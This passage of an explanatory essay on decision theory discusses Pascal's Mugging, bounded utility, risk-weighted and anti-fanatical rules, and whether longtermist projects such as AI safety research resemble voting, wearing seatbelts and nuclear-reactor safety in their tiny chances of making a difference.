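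A compromise would let utility grow forever, but very slowly. Ordinary diminishing returns are not enough. If utility were the logarithm of the number of lives, saving 10^10^10^10 lives would still count as 10^10^10, and the Mugger could name a larger number. The utility function would have to grow so slowly that perhaps no computer could calculate it. Kokotajlo thinks such a function has most of the drawbacks of a bounded function, so it might as well be bounded.

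### Changing the decision rule

Someone who accepts the probabilities and the utilities can still combine them differently. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) lets an agent's attitude to risk affect how much each probability counts. For a gamble that yields either one prize or nothing, the theory multiplies the prize's utility by r(p) instead of the probability p. If r(p) is p², a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1 in a million. Buchak designed the theory to make sense of the Allais paradox, in which people's choices favor certainty in a way that expected utility can't explain.

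Risk-weighting has to be very severe to stop the Mugger. If his chance of being honest is 1 in 10^10^10, squaring that chance raises the number of zeros from ten billion to twenty billion, which makes almost no difference when 10^10^10^10 lives are at stake. Risk-weighting also violates the sure-thing principle, under which we should ignore possibilities that are the same whatever we do. If rain would keep you indoors whatever you packed, how pleasant it is indoors shouldn't affect your packing.

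The usual defence of expected utility is that following it is very likely to produce the best results in the long run. Kosonen answers with a story in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. If Pascal wins, there is bliss across distant galaxies, and if he loses, everyone on Earth suffers fifty years of agony. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one win in twenty million tosses is one in a googolplex. But the prize is a thousand googolplex happy planets, so Pascal keeps accepting. The result is almost certainly a billion years of torment, and a policy of refusing would almost certainly have produced better results. The long-run defence therefore fails in the cases where people most want to reject expected utility.

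Kokotajlo also considers letting remote outcomes cancel out. This resembles a common answer to the problem of cluelessness, which the philosopher James Lenman raised in 2000. Helping an old woman across the street will eventually change where hurricanes strike and which children are born. These effects matter far more than her happiness, but we have no idea whether they will be good or bad. The common answer is that walking past would be just as likely to cause a hurricane, so we can leave hurricanes out of the comparison. If the same were true of portals and genies, we could compare actions by their ordinary effects alone.

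For hurricanes, it's enough that the two chances are almost equal. If helping her raises the chance of one by a trillionth of a trillionth, the harm is still negligible. For the Mugger, almost equal is not enough. Let N be 10^10^10, and suppose that paying him has a 1/N chance of saving 10^10^10^10 lives, while giving to AMF has a 1/(N + 1) chance of doing the same. The difference is:

1/N − 1/(N + 1) = 1/(N × (N + 1)) ≈ 1/N²

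This is about 1 in 10^20,000,000,000. But 10^10^10^10 is 10^N, so paying the Mugger saves about 10^(N − 20,000,000,000) more lives in expectation. N has ten billion zeros, so subtracting twenty billion barely changes it. The few lives that AMF saves for certain are negligible by comparison.

The example limits Kokotajlo's first answer to the Mugger. He sums up that answer in the third post as the claim that giving to AMF is more likely to lead to the rescue than paying the Mugger. If that is right, we should give to AMF, however small the difference in probability. But if we had even the faintest reason to think that paying the Mugger was more likely to lead to the rescue, we would have to pay him. In both cases the difference in probability alone decides what we should do, so we still can't choose by comparing ordinary effects.

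Kokotajlo doubts that the chances cancel exactly. If they don't, choices may depend on which actions a hypothetical genie would like best. If we allow infinitely good outcomes, the best action is whichever has the highest chance of producing one.

Kokotajlo's last option is to give up on formulas, think carefully and do what seems best. People make most decisions this way, and it has worked fairly well. But it is prone to bias, and when two people's judgements differ, neither can easily follow the other's reasoning. He suggests that this approach may be "the best of a bad lot" and that formal arguments can still improve our judgement.

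Tarsney makes a much less demanding proposal, which isn't on Kokotajlo's list. As Kosonen's survey describes it, rationality only requires us to respect stochastic dominance, the principle behind Wilkinson's Egypt argument. If we are uncertain enough about the rest of the universe, an option with higher expected utility often stochastically dominates its rivals. This happens less readily when the option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of a vast prize, so we can often, but not always, rationally refuse such gambles.

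### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Later work shows that some of these costs are unavoidable. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory is fanatical. A timid theory sometimes refuses a tiny drop in probability, however much the prize grows. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. These are the three possible responses to the devil's chain of deathbed deals.

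In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, a talk about the paper, Thomas illustrates the cost of timidity with a cosmic coin that is a trillionth as likely to land on its edge as on heads. Option A leads to n people existing if the coin lands on heads or its edge. Option B leads to those n people and a trillion times as many others existing, but only if it lands on heads. In some case like this, B is no better than A under a timid theory, because B is slightly less likely to pay off.

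But suppose the n people who exist if the coin lands heads live in a distant galaxy and will exist whichever option we choose. Then A adds n people with probability q, while B adds a trillion times as many people with a trillion times the probability. B seems obviously better.

Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinity. It implies that any chance of a finite prize, however small, is better than any finite utopia if the prize is good enough. The same chance of an infinite prize must be at least as good, so a reckless person should give up utopia for any chance of an infinite reward.

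The proof doesn't assume expected utility, so replacing the decision rule doesn't avoid the result. Someone who does maximise expected utility is timid if their utility function is bounded and reckless if it is unbounded. A leverage penalty doesn't remove the recklessness, but makes us less likely to face a gamble that reveals it. Kokotajlo, who knew the result from Beckstead's 2013 thesis, thinks it weakens the Mugger as a reason to abandon expected utility, since any replacement will have much the same difficulties.

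### Small differences in probability

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that even the timid theories don't do what their supporters want. Philosophers usually discuss a choice between a sure good and a tiny chance of a vast one, but real choices rarely look like this. For example, a voter's candidate already has a fair chance of winning, and one more vote raises it very slightly. Anyone who dislikes giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one should also dislike giving it up for a tiny increase in an already large chance.

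Tail discounting doesn't prevent this. If an action raises the probability of a vast good from 50% to 50.0001%, ignoring the extreme ends of the probability distribution doesn't remove the increase. A bounded utility function may not prevent it either. If the world will probably turn out so well that its utility is close to the upper limit, saving one more life adds almost nothing, and slightly reducing the chance of disaster can be worth more.

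A rule that always resisted such trades would lead to cyclic preferences. Suppose someone would always rather add one happy life for certain than improve an outcome that has a 1 in 1,000 chance, however large the improvement. She starts with a lottery of 1,000 equally likely tickets, each creating 1,000 happy lives. We offer to add one life to every ticket if we can take 1,000 lives from ticket 1. She accepts, because the extra life is certain and the loss has only a 1 in 1,000 chance. We make the same offer for ticket 2, ticket 3 and so on. After 1,000 trades, every ticket has gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,000, so she is back to the lottery she started with. She preferred each lottery to the one before it, so her preferences form a cycle.

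The argument has only three premises besides the rule itself: preferences shouldn't form cycles, a sure better outcome beats a sure worse one, and any outcome could be at least slightly better or worse. If someone ignores only much smaller differences in probability, her preferences still form a cycle, but it is much longer, which makes her harder to exploit.

Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should not adopt its opposite. They can instead have incomplete preferences, with no preference between the sure good and the long shot, but without regarding them as equal. Adding a small bonus to one option need not make them prefer it. To avoid being exploited, they have to remember what they have turned down and not later accept something worse. Tarsney also thinks people can rationally maximise a bounded utility function, with the limits as high or low as they like. Kokotajlo's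 preferred solution would then be one reasonable attitude among several, and people who reasonably set different limits could disagree about the same long shot.

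## Are longtermist projects different from voting and seatbelts?

Some changes to expected utility reasoning that would rule out paying the Mugger would also rule out longtermist work. In his fourth post, Kokotajlo argues that most of these changes would rule out ordinary behaviour too, such as voting and wearing a seatbelt. He says longtermist projects "shelter within the herd" of such behaviour. His test case is theoretical research on AI safety, which he considers the most speculative of the mainstream longtermist projects.

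### The critics' case

The journalist Dylan Matthews criticised this kind of research in a 2015 Vox article. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a reply to Matthews, quotes the estimate he was discussing, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that the future could hold 10^52 lives of 100 years each if people learn to travel between solar systems and emulate human brains on computers. Matthews asked how likely a $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, is to prevent extinction. According to Kokotajlo, the argument is that a chance of 10^-67 is as easy to believe as a chance of 10^-18. With 10^52 lives at stake, the donation would save an expected 10^34 lives at the higher probability and a quadrillionth of a life at the lower one.

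Masrani objects to using such numbers at all. The essay *against longtermism* takes an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in which a donor called Shivani has $10,000 to give. They suppose that $1 billion of grants would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, and that 10^15 people will live in the future. Shivani's share would then save 100,000 lives in expectation, while AMF would save about three with the same money. Masrani points out that the AMF figure is based on careful measurement, while the other numbers are made up. Masrani would compare guesses only with other guesses, because otherwise anyone can beat any charity's figure by inventing a larger one.

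Owen, the commenter who recommended Kokotajlo's posts, replied that this would rule out many uses of expected value that work well in practice. Traders, for example, rely on subjective probabilities all the time. Owen also mentioned seatbelts, but that example doesn't rebut Masrani's argument, because we know from accident statistics how well seatbelts work.

### Kokotajlo's comparison

Kokotajlo answers Matthews by arguing that intuition is useless for numbers this small but comparisons can help. He imagines trying to convince the US President that you are God by pointing at a patch of the White House lawn three times and having a meteor land there each time. He puts the chance of this at 10^-66. Joining MIRI, he argues, is surely more likely to save the world than that, so 10^-67 is much too low. His calculation overstates the Earth's surface area by a factor of about 12,000. The correct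 figure gives about 10^-54, which makes his point stronger.

Matthews's uncertainty also doesn't lead to a middle figure. Someone who thinks 10^-67 and 10^-18 equally likely should put the overall chance at half of 10^-18, which still makes the donation worth 5 × 10^33 lives. But the Mugger exploits uncertainty in the same way, so Kokotajlo needs better estimates than these. He offers the following:

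| Action | Chance that it makes the difference |
|---|---|
| Joining MIRI, by one model | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| Joining MIRI, by another model | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million |
| Wearing a seatbelt on a 100-mile drive | 1 in 1 million |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 1 in 10 million |

Kokotajlo originally credited the two models to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. A reader later pointed out that a different group, the Oxford Prioritisation Project, had built them, apparently without MIRI's involvement. One of the models used what the group called "the MIRI method", which probably caused the confusion. Kokotajlo agreed to correct the post.

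The voting figure comes from Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin, who studied the 2008 election. They found that one vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election in the few states where it mattered most, but only a 1 in 60 million chance for the average voter. This supports Kokotajlo's argument, since it means many people vote on odds near the bottom of the range for joining MIRI. Rob Wiblin made a similar comparison earlier in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*.

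Voting takes an hour and putting on a seatbelt takes a second, but joining MIRI takes up a career, so Kokotajlo adds the more demanding example of nuclear safety. Existing reactors have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage each year, and engineers spend much time and money reducing this to 1 in 10 million in new designs. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends ignoring small probabilities, argues that a theory can demand enormous sacrifices without being fanatical, if it demands them only when success is likely.

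Reactors are also a better answer to Masrani than seatbelts. If 400 reactors of the new design ran for a century, we would expect 0.004 cases of core damage, so nobody can check the 1 in 10 million figure by counting accidents, and engineers have to calculate it from a model. They have data on pumps and valves, but AI safety researchers have nothing comparable for a catastrophe that has never happened. The probabilities are similar in size, but the evidence for them is much weaker in the case of AI.

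### Three different chances

One person's chance of preventing a catastrophe depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how likely the whole effort is to prevent it, and how much that person adds to the effort. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers prevent it, and a 1 in 10 chance that they would succeed in that case. The research as a whole then has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If 10,000 researchers contribute equally, each adds a 1 in a million chance.

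A commenter on the first post quoted Yudkowsky's point that when a large effort must either succeed or fail, each small contribution has only a small chance of mattering. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison with Pascal's Wager is fair only if the whole effort has only a tiny chance of success. The Mugger's scheme meets that condition, because his story would be no more believable if a million people gave him $5 each.

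The figures in the table are from 2018 or earlier, and newer ones mostly concern how likely a catastrophe is. Tarsney, writing in 2026, cites a forecasting study in which the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 1%. Choosing between these figures changes a researcher's estimated chance of making the difference by a factor of six, while the range in each of the 2018 models spans a factor of a thousand. The growth of the field lowers that chance, because one more researcher is now a much smaller share of the effort. When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, estimated that doubling the work on AI safety would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a serious catastrophe, the whole field had about $10 million a year.

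### Cutoffs and bounds

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism. An interview with Kosonen, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, lists some proposed cutoffs. In the eighteenth century, Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, and Monton recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. Applied to single acts, Buffon's and Condorcet's cutoffs exclude voting, wearing a seatbelt on one drive and most of the probability range for joining MIRI, while Monton's excludes none of these. A cutoff that kept voting but excluded MIRI would have to fall in a very narrow gap, if one exists.

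Kosonen also considers whether a cutoff would make the future too small to matter, because we would have to ignore unlikely possibilities such as settling space. On Kosonen's figures, $10,000 saves 2.5 lives through AMF or reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. AI safety is then better than AMF if more than 25 billion people will live in the far future, which Kosonen starts a century from now. A steady population of 11 billion with 80-year lives would reach that number in less than two centuries after that. For asteroid detection to be better than AMF, there would have to be 83,000 trillion future people, which would take about 600 million years at the same population.

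However, a chance of 1 in 10 billion is a thousand times smaller than Kokotajlo's figure for a vote, so a probability cutoff could rule out this donation but not voting. Kokotajlo would say we should compare the donation with a political donation of the same size, which might be no more likely to decide an election.

A bounded utility function might separate longtermist projects from voting and seatbelts more easily. Kokotajlo points out that a bound can't reverse the order of two projects with equal chances of success, because it only brings their values closer together. A bound can count against longtermist work only if that work is less likely to succeed than the alternatives.

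Suppose that joining MIRI has only a 10^-12 chance of preventing extinction. A critic could say that saving 10^40 people is only 10^12 times as good as saving one, so joining MIRI is only as good as saving one life. But to keep the usual case for voting, the critic must also say that helping ten billion people is almost ten billion times as good as helping one. Kokotajlo finds this "suspiciously convenient", because the value of helping more people would have to level off just above the Earth's present population, late enough to preserve the case for voting but early enough to limit the value of preventing extinction.

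This combination is easy to construct, though. If B is 10^12, the function from the previous section, U(n) = B × n / (n + B), produces it smoothly, counting ten billion lives as 9.9 billion and 10^40 lives as 10^12. Someone might choose this value of B for reasons unrelated to voting.

But at 1 in 100 million, the lowest probability in the 2018 models, joining MIRI would still be worth 10,000 lives. Reducing that to 100 lives, which AMF could save for $700,000 at Kokotajlo's price, requires a B of about ten billion. With that B, an election that affects 300 million people would keep 97% of its value. A bound can therefore separate voting from AI safety, but only if it is close to the present population and the chance of success is near the bottom of Kokotajlo's range.

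People who follow their gut can also treat voting and AI safety differently, simply because they like one and dislike the other. Kokotajlo worries that people put extinction in the same category as Pascal's Mugging because both involve gigantic stakes. They may then penalise a project for having a better outcome than another project with the same chance of success, which is hard to defend.

### Does repetition make seatbelts different?

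Wearing a seatbelt on one drive will almost certainly make no difference, but millions of seatbelts reliably save lives. If people drive a trillion miles a year, Kokotajlo's figures imply that seatbelts save about 10,000 lives a year. Humanity can go extinct at most once, so longtermists can't rely on the law of large numbers in the same way. Kokotajlo thinks this objection is worth developing.

It applies even to a single driver. Someone who drives 600,000 miles in a lifetime has about a 1 in 170 chance of being saved by always wearing a seatbelt. That chance is much higher than any in the table, and it takes only one simple habit. Voting is a closer comparison, because even a voter in a close state who votes in fifteen presidential elections has only about a 1 in 700,000 chance of deciding one.

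A commenter on the first post suggested looking at everything humanity might spend. If it spends $70 billion on reducing the risk of extinction, that pays for ten million grants of $7,000. If each has an independent 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 63%

If the chance is 1 in a trillion per grant, the combined chance is only 1 in 100,000, and the commenter would be much more sceptical of spending the money.

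The 63% depends heavily on the outcomes being independent. Car crashes are mostly separate events, but research grants might all fail for a shared reason, such as the field having misunderstood the problem. If there is only a 1% chance that the field is on the right track, ten million grants together have at most a 1% chance of success.

Kokotajlo asks which acts we should group together. One person's seatbelt use on Christmas Day is too small a group for the law of large numbers to help, but all seatbelt use is large enough. Longtermists could likewise group all decisions that affect the risk of extinction, and people have made trillions of those decisions in human history. If the universe is infinite, every act is repeated somewhere, but it would be strange if the choice between bednets and preventing nuclear war depended on the size of the universe.

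Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that we should consider each decision as part of a larger series. All but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value throughout the series, and Zhao thinks this should guide each choice. Tarsney's earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), reports a general consensus that long-run arguments for expected value fail. The usual versions assume infinitely many independent gambles, but people face only a finite number.

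Kosonen thinks the strongest small-probability argument against longtermism is that one person is very unlikely to make a difference. In reply, Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it and a small downside to firing. If every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although firing all the systems would probably have stopped it. A rule that avoids this result must account for what the operators can do together. Kosonen argues that the same rule would support longtermist work, because longtermists can also do more together.

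One reader objected that a utilitarian has no reason to care about the group's chance of success, since each person controls only their own choice. That may be right, but a person who reasons this way and ignores tiny chances also has no reason to vote in order to affect the result.

### The difference you make or the world that results

So far, we have measured an action's utility by the difference it makes. Saving one life has a utility of 1, and a vote that changes nothing has a utility of 0. Decision theorists usually assign utility to the whole world that results, including everything that would have happened anyway. The two approaches rank actions the same way if utility is simply the number of lives, but the rankings can differ once we bound utility or ignore small probabilities.

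Kokotajlo illustrates the problem with guards on a border that a government has closed to contain a plague. Each guard can save several refugees for certain by letting them through, at a small risk of spreading the disease to millions. If lives saved have diminishing value, each guard may do best to open the gate, but if they all do, millions will die. The government would then be right to order the border closed, even though each guard would be right to disobey.

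Kokotajlo suspects that the case for longtermism looks stronger when we consider the whole world. Saving one life for certain seems very different from a 1 in a million chance of saving a vast number. But suppose humanity already has a 90% chance of a long future. The choice is then between a world with that 90% chance and one more life saved, and a world with a 90.0001% chance of a long future. These look almost the same, so a rule that treats them very differently is harder to justify.

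The choice also affects what we ignore under tail discounting, which removes the best and worst outcomes. Kosonen points out that extinction is probably in neither group, because there is a reasonable chance that the future will be better than extinction and a reasonable chance that it will contain enough suffering to be worse. Tail discounting therefore keeps extinction in the calculation, even if extinction is very unlikely.

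Kosonen also considers a version that measures how much each option improves on a baseline and removes the largest gains and losses. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, this version ignores a 1 in a million chance of preventing extinction. But it also ignores the benefit of wearing a seatbelt on one drive and leaves the asteroid defences unused.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Tarsney argues that we may have to favour reducing extinction risk even if we don't accept expected utility. The argument relies instead on stochastic dominance, the principle behind Wilkinson's Egypt example. It also assumes that the value of the world is the sum of everyone's welfare, including that of people and animals who lived long ago, a total we know very little about.

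Suppose the middle half of our probability for it spans a hundred trillion lives. As in the Egypt example, a single life rarely decides whether the world reaches a given level of value, and here the chance is roughly 1 in a hundred trillion. If our uncertainty also has thick enough tails, an action with much more than that chance of preventing extinction is better by stochastic dominance. Making the future larger hardly changes this threshold.

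Tarsney compares spending $3,500 on public health, which saves about one life, with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. On cautious assumptions, spending it on protection against engineered diseases reduces that risk by about 1 in 7 trillion. A more optimistic estimate, for extinction risk in general, is 1 in 3 billion. Tarsney divides both figures by 100, because humanity might survive this century and still not have a vast future. The results fall on either side of Tarsney's threshold, but Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would probably favour reducing the risk. Even a 1 in 100 chance that the optimistic estimate is right would be enough.

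The stochastic dominance argument doesn't support every long shot that maximising expected value does. You might be carrying a new disease that could end humanity, without any symptoms. If the future is valuable enough, maximising expected value could require you to wear full protective equipment to work every day. Stochastic dominance probably doesn't require this, because the chance of preventing extinction is so small compared with the burden.

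### How small is too small?

Kokotajlo's argument works only if longtermist projects have roughly the chances of success that their supporters believe they have. If the chances are several orders of magnitude lower, there may be a good rule that excludes these projects but keeps voting and seatbelts. Kokotajlo thinks supporting the projects would be unwise if their chances were around 10^-20.

Kokotajlo uses the supporters' own probabilities because he is asking whether they are victims of a Mugging. A friend who buys a lottery ticket because she has miscalculated the odds is wrong about the lottery, but she is still trying to maximise expected utility. Likewise, someone who gives AI safety research a much lower chance of success than longtermists do should accuse them of overconfidence.

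The size of the future matters here too. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that surviving this century may achieve little if humanity faces a similar risk in every later one. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity can expect to last about another 100 centuries, long enough for 1.4 trillion people at a population of 11 billion. A 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction is then worth about 140,000 lives, so a career in AI safety can look worthwhile even without a vast future.

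Tarsney also replies that even a tiny chance of a vast future is enough. A one in a billion billion chance of Bostrom's 10^52 lives is worth 10^34 lives in expectation. But if the chance of preventing extinction is 1 in 10 million, the combined chance of bringing about such a future is 10^-25. That is well below Kokotajlo's limit, so a longtermist who relies on this calculation can no longer point to voters and drivers who accept similar odds.
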